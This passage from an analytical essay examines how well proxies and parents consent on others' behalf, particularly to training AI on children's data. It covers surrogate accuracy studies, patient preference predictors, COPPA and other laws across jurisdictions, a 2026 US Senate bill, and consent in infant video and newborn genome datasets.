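A proxy can agree to something the person would have refused, or refuse something the person would have accepted. Bryant and colleagues cite an earlier study by Coppolino and Ackerson on research in intensive care, where the rate at which proxies consented when the patient would not have was 16 per cent for a low-risk study and 20.3 per cent for a high-risk one. They also cite studies in which proxies often followed their own preferences and turned down research that the patient wanted. In two-thirds of the disagreements in their own ordinary trial, the proxy refused when the patient would have accepted.

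Proxies were more willing than patients in *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research* (Pfeilsticker, Siqueri and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 208 patient-proxy pairs in two São Paulo hospitals. About 74 per cent of the patients would volunteer for a study, while 87 per cent of the proxies would enrol them, and kappa was again 0.11. So a hospital can't correct proxies' answers by assuming they are too cautious.

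Wrongly consenting is worse than wrongly refusing, because it exposes the person to something she would have forbidden, while a wrong refusal prevents a contribution she would have liked to make. This is a reason to refuse when the proxy can't tell what she would have chosen and nothing urgent depends on the answer.

One likely cause of both errors is that proxies rely on their own preferences. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) asked both members of 90 family pairs in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but at only 0.42 with the relative's. After the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own views, the correlation with the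 relative's ranking fell to 0.26. Relying on one's own preferences has some merit because relatives often share views, but it fails when they differ.

Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, because Pfeilsticker and colleagues asked proxies whether they would authorise the research, not what the patient would say. A daughter might know that her father would volunteer and still refuse because she thinks he has been through enough. She would be applying the best interests standard, and a low kappa would then reflect disagreement about the proxy's role as much as ignorance of the patient's wishes.

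### Predicting from other people's answers

If a fixed rule predicts patients' choices as well as proxies do, a hospital could use the rule instead. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on opinion surveys of Americans. Using only the patient's prognosis, it predicts that she will want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives her at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the published cases with enough detail to apply the rule, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time and proxies were right 78.4 per cent of the time. These cases were probably easier to predict than the full set.

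Many philosophers think that respecting a patient takes more than correctly predicting their choice. They object that a proxy should decide for the reasons the patient would have endorsed, which an average of other people's answers cannot supply (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026, *Paediatric Preference Prediction*). Some ethicists therefore propose a personalised predictor, a large language model (a system trained to produce text) trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and records. In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they had not yet finished or formally tested a full prototype.

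The closest existing system uses survey answers instead of personal writing. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained models on data from 1,811 Swiss respondents to predict whether each would want resuscitation, and reached at most 70.6 per cent accuracy. Earp and colleagues consider this promising because it equals or beats typical estimates for human proxies. But in the part of the same survey that Meier and colleagues analysed, 63 per cent of people wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would be right about 63 per cent of the time, perhaps seven points less than the model.

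Language models have done better on questions outside medicine. Earp and colleagues cite a model, personalised with interviews, that predicted people's attitudes and preferences about 85 per cent as accurately as the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Nobody knows yet how well such a model would predict a decision about a feeding tube or a voice recording.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) are unnecessary if a patient's emails show what she wanted, because her family can read the emails in context. If the emails don't show this, he argues, P4s are unhelpful, because the model falls back on what people in general want and presents it as her own view. The argument is strong in these two extreme cases. But some patients may leave thousands of messages that each reveal a little,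 more than any relative could read and weigh, and a model might help there. Its users would need to see the messages behind its answer to tell which case they were in.

Proxies are fairly open to using patient preference predictors. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 supported a predictor if it improved accuracy. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, whatever the patient might have preferred. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. The other five saw no use for a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

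Using a personalised predictor to decide whether someone's data may be used is circular. Suppose Daniel wants to know whether his mother, Ruth, would let a university train a model on her recorded chats. He could have a language model trained on those chats and ask it, but he would then have trained a model on them before knowing whether she would allow it. Earp and colleagues suggest that people should ideally give permission for such use before they lose capacity, and that otherwise a proxy could consent or the developer could use only public material. If Ruth had given permission in advance, somebody could have asked her about the university at the same time. If Daniel consents for her, the tool meant to check his judgment depends on that judgment. Using only public material doesn't help in the case of the boy in the video, because the dispute there is about whether posting a clip publicly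 permits training on it.

The circularity is not complete, because a predictor can run on a local machine without sending data to anyone, as Earp and colleagues note, and Daniel could delete it afterwards. Ruth might well have minded that less than a commercial release, though he would be guessing about that too. A population rule avoids most of the problem, because its data come from other people who agreed to answer a survey. Making such a rule for data use would require asking many people whether they would allow training on their recordings, by whom and on what terms.

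Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that forecasts of what a child will later want can't support substituted judgment as they might for an adult, though they may inform a view of the child's best interests. They also warn that such predictions can be self-reinforcing. Parents who are told that their son won't mind publicity may film him constantly, and he may grow up not minding as a result.

### Proxies deciding about data

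Few researchers have compared people's own answers about the use of their data with the answers their proxies give. The closest evidence comes from intensive care. In *Surrogate and patient discrepancy regarding consent for critical care research*, Newman, Smart and colleagues (2012) asked 69 patients and their proxies about seven hypothetical studies of increasing risk. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.41, and disagreement increased with risk. Pfeilsticker and colleagues report that the pairs in Newman's study disagreed less than 5 per cent of the time about a study that only collected data, and about half the time about a randomised trial.

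That result is weak evidence that proxies can predict choices about data, because nearly everyone agrees to such studies. Among the São Paulo patients who were open to research at all, 93 per cent would let researchers use their medical records, and 94 per cent of the proxies who answered would allow it. Two people who each say yes that often will usually match, even if one knows nothing about the other. Accuracy matters most for the 11 of 151 patients who would probably or definitely have said no, and if the Michigan results are a guide, proxies would fail to predict most of their refusals.

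Agreement falls when the data are more sensitive. In *Perspectives of decisional surrogates and patients regarding critical illness genetic research*, Freeman, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2016) asked proxies for critically ill adults about a genetic study, then asked the patients once they had recovered. The answers matched in 70.8 per cent of 192 pairs. About 78 per cent of all the proxies were willing. If the patients were about as willing, and a match meant both leaned the same way, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 65 per cent of pairs. Proxies were no less willing to allow genetic research than other research, but they worried about confidentiality.

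None of these studies covered training a commercial AI model, and the differences probably make a proxy's task harder. The patients were thinking of a hospital that had just treated them, and most of the willing ones in São Paulo gave helping other people in future as a reason. A company that wants someone's voice for a product lacks that goodwill, so answers are likely to split more evenly, as they did for the adaptive trial. Few families have discussed the question, which also makes it harder for a proxy to answer. Daniel knows about his mother's unlisted number, which is more specific evidence than many of these proxies had, but he still has to infer her view of machine learning from her choice about a telephone directory.

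Researchers have mostly compared parents and children as groups, and even identical percentages would not show that each parent had judged their own child correctly. *Adolescent and Parent Perspectives on Digital Phenotyping in Youths With Chronic Pain* reports how 103 adolescents and 99 parents answered questions about research that would collect data from the young people's phones. Use of the microphone was acceptable to 38 per cent of the adolescents and 53 per cent of the parents. The study found no statistically significant differences between the groups on research uses, but a real difference could easily go undetected in samples this small.

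Parents may respond differently to a real request than to a hypothetical one. *Cohort profile*, an account of genetic data collection in a long-running German household survey, reports an overall consent rate of 58 per cent, but only 228 of 875 eligible children under 17 (26 per cent) took part.

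## Parents' consent to the use of children's data online

In the United States, a company that wants personal information from a young child often needs a parent's consent first. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a regulation. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the current text of that regulation, protects children under 13. It applies to commercial websites and apps that target children, and to other commercial services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13.

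The COPPA rule covers only information that a company collects online from a child. The boy's mother uploaded the video of him, and the company that trained on it copied it from the video site, so on a plain reading neither the site nor the company needed his parents' consent under the rule. If he uploads a video of himself to a children's site when he is nine, the rule will apply, because a video showing a child's face counts as personal information.

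### What happens when a parent is asked

A hypothetical nine-year-old, Maya, wants a reading app in which an AI tutor listens to her read and chats with her about the story. The company may collect a parent's email address to ask permission. It must then send the parent a notice listing what data it will collect, how it intends to use the data, and which third parties will get the data and why. The notice must be clear and contain nothing unrelated. If no parent answers within a reasonable time, the company must delete the contact details.

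The company must then check who is answering. Its method must be "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person is the child's parent, and the regulation lists several that qualify. A parent can send back a signed form, use a payment card that triggers a notice to the account holder, ring a staffed phone line, join a video call, or answer multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't. A parent can also submit a photo ID, which software compares with a picture of the parent's face before a trained employee confirms the match. All of these methods are better at telling adults from children than at telling parents from other adults, so Maya's aunt could pass some of them with her own credit card or passport.

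One parent's consent is enough, so Maya's mother can agree without asking her father. But the company must let a parent refuse further use of the child's data at any time, and the regulation doesn't limit this right to the parent who consented. Maya's father can therefore stop the use her mother allowed, but her mother can consent again.

A parent's permission covers the practices in the notice, and the company has to ask again before any material change to them. A company may not make a game or other activity conditional on a child's giving more information than is reasonably necessary for that activity. The FTC (2025), in its commentary on the latest amendments, treats this as an outright prohibition even where a parent has consented. The rule is a little like the ceiling on risk in American research ethics, but it limits the amount of data instead.

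After consenting, Maya's mother can see what the company has collected, refuse further use and order deletion. The company may then close Maya's account. Maya has none of these powers. The rule does not require the company to ask whether she agrees, even when she turns 13.

Even if her mother does nothing, the company may keep the information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. Information is deleted when the company no longer holds it in retrievable form, a test that is hard to apply to a model's weights. Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, points out that the FTC didn't explain what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent after the data have been used to train a model, though the agency has in some cases ordered companies to delete models as well. The FTC also didn't explain whether the consent requirement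 covers data that companies collected before the amendments and now use for training.

### Training by someone else and training by the company itself

The FTC approved the amendments by five votes to none, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The most important amendment for AI concerns disclosure to third parties. Parents could already agree to collection while refusing disclosure, but companies must now get separate verifiable consent for disclosure unless it is integral to the service.

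The FTC told commenters that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer is asking for. For example, a game platform may have to send a player's details to the game's publisher for the game to load. Disclosures for money, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. So Maya's mother has to agree specifically before the app can give Maya's recordings to a speech company for training, and the app can't deny Maya access if her mother refuses.

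The FTC lets a company ask the second question in the same sequence of screens as the first, or wait until the child tries a feature that shares data. Either way, the parent has to take a separate action to consent, and that action doesn't count if the design tricked her into it.

The regulation requires a parent's consent for any "collection, use, or disclosure". Training is a use, so a company that trains its own model on Maya's recordings must mention this in the notice and get a parent's agreement. The new requirement for separate consent applies only to disclosure to third parties, and training on the company's own servers isn't disclosure. Davis Polk, another law firm, also describes the requirement as one for third-party disclosure. One "yes" can therefore cover both the reading lessons and the training, and Maya's mother can't accept the lessons and decline the training unless the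 company lets her.

The ban on excessive collection probably doesn't help her, because the tutor needs the recordings for the lesson and training reuses the same files. The retention rule helps a little. In its commentary, the FTC accepts that a company may collect children's data for several purposes, including improving its service, if its online notice states each purpose with a business need and a time for deletion. But a parent who reads "to improve our service" may not realise that the phrase could cover training a model. A company that meant training would be much safer legally if it wrote "training".

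A company that doesn't disclose children's information may also use a weaker check on the parent's identity, an email or text message followed by a confirming step such as a second message. A couple of emails can therefore be enough for the company to get consent to train on a nine-year-old's voice internally.

Treating outsiders more strictly makes some sense, since every extra copy of a recording is another chance for it to leak. But the distinction weakens if the company later releases the model. Disclosure under the rule includes making a child's information public in identifiable form "by any means", so releasing a model from which people could extract Maya's voice might count as disclosure. A company could contest that reading, and the answer would depend on how easily people could extract her voice.

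Many small apps send the child's words to a larger company's model and pass back the reply, without training a model themselves. Under the rule's definitions, the larger company isn't a third party as long as it only supports the app's internal operations and uses the data for nothing else. If it keeps Maya's chats to improve its own general model, it becomes a third party, and the app needs the separate consent. Whether her mother is asked for that consent therefore depends on the app's contract with the larger company, which she will never see.

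### When a school answers for the parents

Schools sign up whole classes for software, and getting verified consent from every parent can be slow. FTC guidance has for years let schools consent in parents' place, provided the company uses the pupils' data only for the school's educational purposes. In 2024 the agency proposed adding this exception to the regulation. In 2025 it left the exception out because the Department of Education was planning to change its own rules on pupils' records, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. The agency said it would continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

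The 2024 proposal would have let a school authorise a company to use pupils' data to develop and improve the service the school had chosen, but not to advertise. Training Maya's reading tutor on her class's reading might count as improving the service. Training a general speech model that the company sells to call centres almost certainly would not. Because the regulation doesn't include the exception, companies and schools have to work out the boundary from guidance and cases. In 2023, the FTC accused the education platform Edmodo of using pupils' data for advertising and of leaving schools to handle parental consent without properly telling them what that involved.

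When a school consents on parents' behalf, it knows what software a lesson needs, which most parents don't, and children whose parents never answer emails aren't left out. But the school consents for hundreds or thousands of children at once, and it knows very little about what a particular child or her family would want done with a recording of her voice. It may also be getting the software cheaply. Schools are therefore well placed to authorise the use of children's data in lessons, but not its use in training AI models for other purposes.

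When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to younger pupils with school accounts in 2025, it promised not to train its models on their chats. A school that turned Gemini on was therefore deciding only whether pupils could use it, not whether Google could train on their chats.

### Europe, India and China

Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires parental consent only for younger children, and only when a company offers an online service directly to them and relies on consent to use their data. Children can consent for themselves from 16, but member states may lower the age to 13. Germany has kept it at 16, while France has set it at 15. Below the national age, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that they have.

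All of this applies only if the company relies on consent, which is one of several legal bases for using personal data. If it instead claims a "legitimate interest" in training a model on its users' chats, it must weigh that interest against the users' rights, taking particular care if they are children, but Article 8 doesn't require it to ask a parent. Article 8 also doesn't apply to the boy's clip, since nobody offered him a service.

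India went much further in its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The Act defines a child as anyone under 18 and requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing any of a child's personal data, with exemptions for bodies such as schools and clinics. It also forbids tracking children, targeting advertisements at them and processing likely to harm their well-being, even with a parent's consent. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and the main duties begin in 2027. A seventeen-year-old in India will then need a parent's permission to use a chatbot, while a French teenager can decide alone at fifteen.

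The Indian Act gives parents more power over published material than it first appears to. It does not cover personal data that the person concerned has made public, and where that person is a child, its definition of the person includes the parents. A mother who publicly posts a clip of her baby therefore seems to take the clip outside the Act, as if the baby had published it himself.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to process it. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The rules would require a guardian's explicit consent before such a chatbot offers a minor emotional companionship, and users' separate consent before a provider trains on their conversations. That separate consent would cover a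 provider's own training as well as data it passes to others, whereas COPPA lets a company bundle consent to its own training with consent to other uses.

| | A parent decides for children under | When the rule applies | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | A service for children, or one that knows the user's age, collects data from the child | General consent must cover it; separate consent if a third party trains |
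| European Union | 16, or as low as 13 | A company relies on consent for a service offered directly to a child | No parental consent if the company uses another legal basis |
| India | 18 | Almost any processing of a child's data, except data already made public | Parental consent, with some uses banned outright |
| China | 14 | Any processing of the child's personal information | Guardian's consent; separate consent under the 2025 draft for humanlike chatbots |

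### What parents can do about a teenager's chats

COPPA does not cover American teenagers aged 13 to 17, so their parents' control over whether AI companies train on their data has depended mainly on what each company offers. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager turn off training on the teenager's conversations. When Google let parents give children under 13 access to Gemini through its family accounts in 2025, it said it would not train on their chats, so parents did not have to make that choice.

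The OpenAI control lets parents refuse training on their teenager's conversations, but training can go ahead without their permission unless somebody turns it off. The teenager can also unlink the accounts, although the parent is notified. This may be about right for a sixteen-year-old, who has a strong claim to decide who reads his conversations, but it hardly protects a thirteen-year-old whose parents are not paying attention.

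### A bill that would take training out of parents' hands

Senator Edward Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 4199, 2026), in the substitute text he drew up for the Commerce Committee, would forbid a company to train AI on the personal data of a chatbot user it knows to be under 18, or to pass those data to anyone else for training, even with a parent's consent. A second clause would stop the company from processing anything a minor types or uploads, except to answer the minor or deal with risks of harm. Because that clause covers all input, not just personal data, the company couldn't avoid this restriction by removing names from the chats.

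By default, a chatbot could use a minor's personal data to personalise its answers only within a session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent who gave verifiable consent could lengthen those periods, up to 30 days in all. The company would first have to warn the parent that its safeguards may work less well in long, highly personalised conversations. It could not preselect the longer period or make it a condition of using the chatbot, and reversing the choice could take the parent no more steps than making it.

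It makes sense to let parents decide whether their child's data can be used for personalisation, but not whether it can be used for training. A chatbot that draws on a child's algebra work from last week may help that child, so the parent is weighing benefits and risks to the same child and can change the decision if it goes badly. Training mostly benefits other people, and the parent can't easily reverse it.

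The bill has an exception, wider than it may look, that would still let a company process minors' data for the express purpose of finding and testing risks of harm to users, or addressing risks it had identified. If a fifteen-year-old told a chatbot that he was thinking of killing himself, engineers could use the conversation to train a model to recognise such messages, and neither he nor his parents would have a say. That is probably the best use anyone could make of the conversation, but the chats companies could train on would tend to be the most painful ones.

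The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposed the bill two days before the committee voted. Writing for the group in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, Daly (2026) argued that companies would respond by checking everyone's age, because they can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors. The EFF also objected that the harm exception was vague and would let companies collect more from young people, and that the bill's restrictions on design features, such as notifications, interfered with free speech. It supported the limits on training, profiling and sharing, but wanted them to apply to users of every age.

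Markey's text says it doesn't require companies to verify ages or collect new information about them. But a company would count as knowing a user's age if objective circumstances implied it, and a company that guessed wrong would risk penalties, so some would surely check ages to be safe. They could avoid this by giving adults the same protection, as the EFF recommends, but then they couldn't train on adults' chats. So the EFF is probably right about what companies would do. Its objection is a reason to extend the ban to adults, or to be strict about what age checks may collect, but not for companies to train on a fourteen-year-old's chats.

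COPPA has run into the same difficulty, because a service may need to collect a child's data to learn that it needs a parent's consent. In its 2025 commentary, the FTC declined to interpret the rule as allowing companies to collect a visitor's photograph to estimate age without a parent's consent. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency announced it would not act against general and mixed-audience services that collect information without prior parental consent solely to determine age, provided they meet certain conditions.

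Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that minors are especially vulnerable to chatbots that encourage compulsive use and draw on large amounts of their data, and that the Youth AI Privacy Act would curb the business incentives behind such designs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and more than a dozen partner organisations supported the bill. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened some provisions and removed the one that would have let parents sue companies. That would leave enforcement to public officials, so a parent who discovered that a company had trained on her son's chats could only write to an attorney general.

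Others prefer to give parents more control. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by a technology policy think tank, recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and opposes blanket bans and age verification. This is a good approach to bedtime limits, where parents can see the problem, but few parents can see whether a company has trained a model on their child's conversations.

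The committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August 2026. Law360's *Senate Version of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four children's online safety proposals that day, and that they conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators had called "toothless". S. 4199 still needed votes in the full Senate and the House. If it doesn't pass both before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

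### When parents have something to gain

COPPA relies on parents who understand a request to answer it in their child's interest. This is reasonable for most families and most apps, and probably no one is better placed to decide for a nine-year-old. It is least reasonable when the parent earns money from the data.

Parents' conflict of interest is clearest among family vloggers, who publish videos of their home life for an income. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying video creators one to four dollars a minute for unused footage to train on. At those rates, a family with 300 hours of it, mostly of the children, could make $18,000 to $72,000. The parents would decide whether to waive their children's claims and would be paid for waiving them. The unused footage may well be worse for the children than the published videos, since parents presumably cut the tantrums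 and bath times.

COPPA doesn't cover parents who sell footage of their children for AI training, because the buyer gets the footage from the parents and not from the child. Since July 2024 Illinois has required vloggers to set aside a share of their earnings for children who appear regularly in their videos, and California passed a similar law soon afterwards. These laws fairly treat the child as an unpaid worker, but a trust fund doesn't give her a say in whether a company trains a model on a video of her tantrum. In many American states a court has to approve before a parent can settle a child's injury claim, because the parent's interest and the child's might differ. A similar check on selling a child's face and voice for training would be slow and expensive, which might be a good thing if it discouraged sales.

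Parents with no financial interest can also misjudge what a child minds. Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck (2017) surveyed 331 pairs of parents and children for *Parents' and Children's Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media*. The pairs largely agreed about how much the parents shared. But the children thought parents should ask permission more often than the parents thought necessary, and the parents admitted asking less often than they thought they should. The survey didn't cover AI, and sharing with friends is a milder matter than training AI on a child's data. It does suggest that the easiest improvement is for parents to ask the child, at least once the child is old enough to answer.

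During the FTC's review, several commenters warned that a second consent would cause "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests stop reading them and click whatever closes the screen. The FTC compromised by letting companies ask both questions in one sitting. An FTC-approved compliance programme told the agency that when services offered verification by a refundable card charge, parents used it at most 11 per cent of the time. Some of the rest will have chosen another method, and others will have been unwilling to enter a card number or given up, so the figure doesn't show that they objected to the data collection.

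Some parents avoid the procedure. Boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Many knew that their children had joined Facebook below its minimum age of 13, and had often helped them sign up. These parents were in a sense consenting, since they had decided that their child could use the site. But COPPA protects only children under 13. If a younger child claims to be 13 and the company doesn't learn the truth, her parents get no notice and no right under COPPA to review or delete the data it collects, and the company can train models on her messages as it would on any teenager's.

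## Children in research, and their own choice when they grow up

An American app company can collect a child's data once a parent agrees, but a university scientist with a government grant usually needs a committee's approval before asking the parent. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires these committees, called institutional review boards, to apply rules known as Subpart D to all research with children that the department conducts or supports. The rules date from 1983 and follow the scheme of the 1977 commission, which limits the risk a parent may accept. They don't apply to a company that trains a video generator with its own money.

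### One parent or two

Under Subpart D, parents give "permission" and children give "assent", and neither counts as consent. HHS defines assent as affirmative agreement and says that failing to object is not enough, so a seven-year-old who sits quietly while a researcher clips on a microphone hasn't assented. The board decides which children can assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. It can excuse researchers from asking children who are too young to consult, and it can let a study go ahead without a capable child's agreement if the study offers an important health benefit that the child can't get elsewhere.

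The number of parents who must agree depends on the risk to the child and on what the child may gain.

| Type of research | Whose permission |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, but may directly benefit the child | One parent can be enough |
| A minor increase over minimal risk, no direct benefit, but likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder | Both parents |
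| Other research into a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Both parents, after the Secretary of HHS has consulted experts and the public |

Where the table requires both parents' consent, one parent may decide alone if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. If a child in state care joins a study in the last two rows, the board must also appoint an advocate who has no connection with the researchers or the guardian organisation. The child then has a proxy with no stake in the decision, which would also help the children of family vloggers.

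Boards usually treat filming ordinary home life as minimal risk, so under Subpart D a mother can enrol her baby for hundreds of hours of recording without the father's signature.

### When the data already exist

Suppose a laboratory with an HHS grant wants to study how babies learn to stand. If it recruits families and films them, Subpart D applies in full. But the laboratory may not need anyone's permission if it instead downloads videos from the internet, including the clip of the ten-month-old boy at the coffee table.

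The federal rules on research cover only data about identifiable living people, so a laboratory that receives transcripts it can't trace to anyone is not doing research on children under those rules. Some reuse of identifiable data is also exempt, including reuse of publicly available information, and HHS lets that exemption apply to children. The laboratory could argue that the mother made the clip public when she posted it. If no exemption fits, the board can waive parental permission, provided the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the children's rights or welfare. It can waive the assent of children who are old enough to give it on the same grounds.

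The exemption for surveys and interviews doesn't extend to children. A researcher who wants to ask twelve-year-olds ten questions about their favourite games needs a board's review, but one who collects ten thousand videos that twelve-year-olds have posted publicly may be exempt. These rules mostly protect children from researchers who approach them. That was sensible when approaching children was the main way to learn about them, but it leaves a gap now that AI researchers can learn a lot about children without meeting any.

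### A camera on a baby's head

Psychologists who study how infants learn have done some of the most careful sharing of children's data for AI. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 500 hours of recordings from three babies in Australia and the United States. Each wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week, from the age of six to eight months until about two or two and a half. Review boards at Stanford University and Skidmore College approved the project, and all three mothers were psychologists.

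The babies couldn't assent, but when one persistently refused to wear the camera, the family put it down nearby and went on filming. This was probably a fair reading of the objection, since a baby who pulls off a headband is most likely complaining about the headband. However, a baby can't protest against the recording itself, because he doesn't understand it.

The researchers asked other people whose faces and voices appeared in the videos for written consent or spoken assent, and left out any video with an identifiable person whose agreement they couldn't get. A visiting neighbour could therefore keep a recording out of the collection, a choice the child who made it didn't have.

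Scientists apply for the footage through Databrary, an online library for videos of child development. They need ethics training and authorisation from an institution with a review board. These precautions matter because the recordings are intimate. Users can search them by activity, including crying, dressing and nursing, and a search for nursing returned 53 videos in 2021. The article gives each child's first name, the places where they lived, and a diagnosis that one boy received at three, after his recordings had ended. A later study of word learning, *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeats the diagnosis, which is scientifically justified because it might affect the results. The boy's family presumably agreed to publish it, but they could not have considered it when they first put the camera on him.

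Computer scientists were already training models on the collection by 2021. The best-known study, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used 61 hours of footage from one of the three children, known as child S. The model turned each video frame and each phrase spoken near the child into a list of numbers. It was trained to produce similar lists for a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different lists for mismatched frames and words. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The result suggested that a learner can pick up some word meanings from ordinary experience without much built-in knowledge of language.

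Researchers are still using Child S's recordings. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) trained a video model on 194 hours of them and used 58,000 labelled frames, also all his. He was seven when Sullivan and colleagues wrote their article, so he is now about thirteen, and researchers have been training models on recordings of his infancy for around half his life. The article doesn't describe any point at which someone will ask him about it.

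He has less to fear from this than a vlogger's child does. The camera pointed outwards, so it recorded his mother's face far more often than his own, and the models recognise objects and don't generate video. His parents also understood research much better than most proxies do. But they chose for him to be a scientific subject known by an initial, and he may not like that when he is older.

### What newer collections ask of parents

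*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest successor to SAYCam, 868 hours of video that 31 families recorded at home. Researchers explained the project to parents in one-to-one conversations, and the parents knew they were contributing to a shared resource. Families left out bath time, and they could mark a video for deletion while recording or retract any part of it during the next six months. The researchers paid them by the minute, with bonuses for questionnaires, and spent $18,370 in total, or about $21 for each hour of usable recording. In 24 of the families at least one parent had a graduate degree, and seven of the 31 were families of researchers in the field.

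The BabyView project planned from the start to train models. Its *Dataset* page lists building computational models as one of two purposes, alongside describing the environments in which children learn. Long and colleagues trained a small language model on the families' transcribed conversations and an image model on 16 million frames. Other researchers run existing AI models over the recordings, as in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analysed 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children.

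Long and colleagues say the parents gave permission for broad sharing within the research community, and they mention no separate question about AI. A parent who agreed to sharing therefore also agreed to whatever models approved researchers later train. Those researchers must promise not to re-identify anyone or redistribute the videos, but the ban on redistribution doesn't obviously cover a model trained on them. Parents have six months to change their minds, and that period ends more than fifteen years before the child could make the choice.

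Other researchers with similar footage have made different choices about sharing it. For *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), an experimenter visited each home when filming ended, watched the video with the parent and deleted whatever the parent wanted removed. The team then judged that sharing the raw footage would be unethical, because it showed people who had never consented and could identify the families. It planned to deposit videos with the faces masked instead. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) made its recordings public. Its 56 participants, the youngest aged seven, wore cameras after the researchers told them this would happen, and guardians signed for the children. The same kind of permission can therefore lead to private or public footage, and a parent needs to know which before signing.

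Permission also gets harder to trace when new datasets reuse older ones. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tests how well AI models understand young children's gestures and other nonverbal behaviour, using videos from three older sources. In the first, a parent-coaching programme, caregivers had consented to research. The researchers kept all of its material out of their public release, which was the most protection any of the three sources got. The second is an archive of research recordings for which the original investigators had documented consent. The third consists of children's videos from YouTube, and for consent the paper refers only to the dataset's terms. Nobody seems to have asked these children's families, yet the children got the least protection.

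### Consent before birth

Parents in England can now give permission, before their child is born, for research on that child. The Generation Study sequences newborns' DNA to look for more than 200 rare conditions that doctors can treat in childhood. Genomics England, a company owned by the British government, runs the study and aims to include 100,000 babies. It had recruited half of them by March 2026, according to Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026), and the health service hopes to offer sequencing to every baby in England by 2035.

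The Genomics Education Programme's *The Generation Study* lists 11 statements, all of which a mother must agree to when she signs up for the study during pregnancy. She can't have her baby tested without letting Genomics England store the genome, along with regular updates from the child's health records, in a library that approved researchers use. Those researchers may work for universities, charities or drug companies. About one baby in a hundred will get a result that suggests a condition, and early treatment could make a great difference to that baby. The other ninety-nine get mostly reassurance in return for their genomes. Requiring parents to accept both the test and the data storage makes sense for a study meant to learn over many years whether the test works, but it puts pressure on parents who want only the test.

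Only one person with parental responsibility has to consent, but Genomics England's *FAQs for healthcare professionals* (2023) tells staff to recommend against joining if the parents disagree. This protects the baby better than letting the willing parent decide.

Genomics England's *Participant Information Sheet* (2024) is frank about commercial use. It asks parents to imagine learning, five years on, that a company used their baby's data to develop a drug, and acknowledges that this makes some people uncomfortable. The sheet doesn't mention AI, although one of the uses it lists is telling harmful genetic changes from harmless ones, which researchers commonly train models to do. Genomics England could easily add a sentence about this.

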